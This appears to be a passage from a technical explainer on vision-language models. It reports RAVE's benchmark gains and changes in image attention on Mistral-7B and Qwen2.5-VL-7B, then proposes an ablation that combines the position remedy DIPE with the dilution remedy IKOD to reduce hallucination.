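Leng and colleagues trained models with and without RAVE on the same data, using the language model Mistral-7B. RAVE raised the average score over nine benchmarks from 29.8 to 32.8. Scores rose by 4.1 points on tests of reading and perception and by 0.9 on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The largest increase was on DocVQA, from 35.9 to 43.6. On average, the RAVE model also gave the image more attention at the first and last answer tokens. The improvement was smaller in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had learned how to divide its attention before the researchers added the new weights.

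The pattern of gains suggests that the model reads fine detail better, rather than that fading attention has been fixed. Answers to document questions are usually a few words long, so little generated text accumulates. The main results don't include a hallucination benchmark.

### Combining position and dilution remedies

CoMemo comes closest to combining the two approaches, but its main comparison changes the positions and adds the memory path at the same time. IKOD combines them unintentionally in the models where merging shifts the query's position. The seven decoding methods that Yang and colleagues use for comparison don't change position indices, so those results don't show whether the benefits of the two approaches add together.

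A direct test would compare IKOD with DIPE, which holds the distance between text and image constant, using four versions of one model: unmodified, with each remedy alone, and with both. A Qwen model would suit the test because IKOD doesn't change the token positions in Qwen models. In the earlier example, the image's share of attention after 512 tokens would be 0.11 with neither remedy, 0.14 with constant distance alone, 0.24 with merged text alone, and 0.29 with both. Measuring CHAIR scores and recall for each version would show whether errors fall as attention to the image rises.
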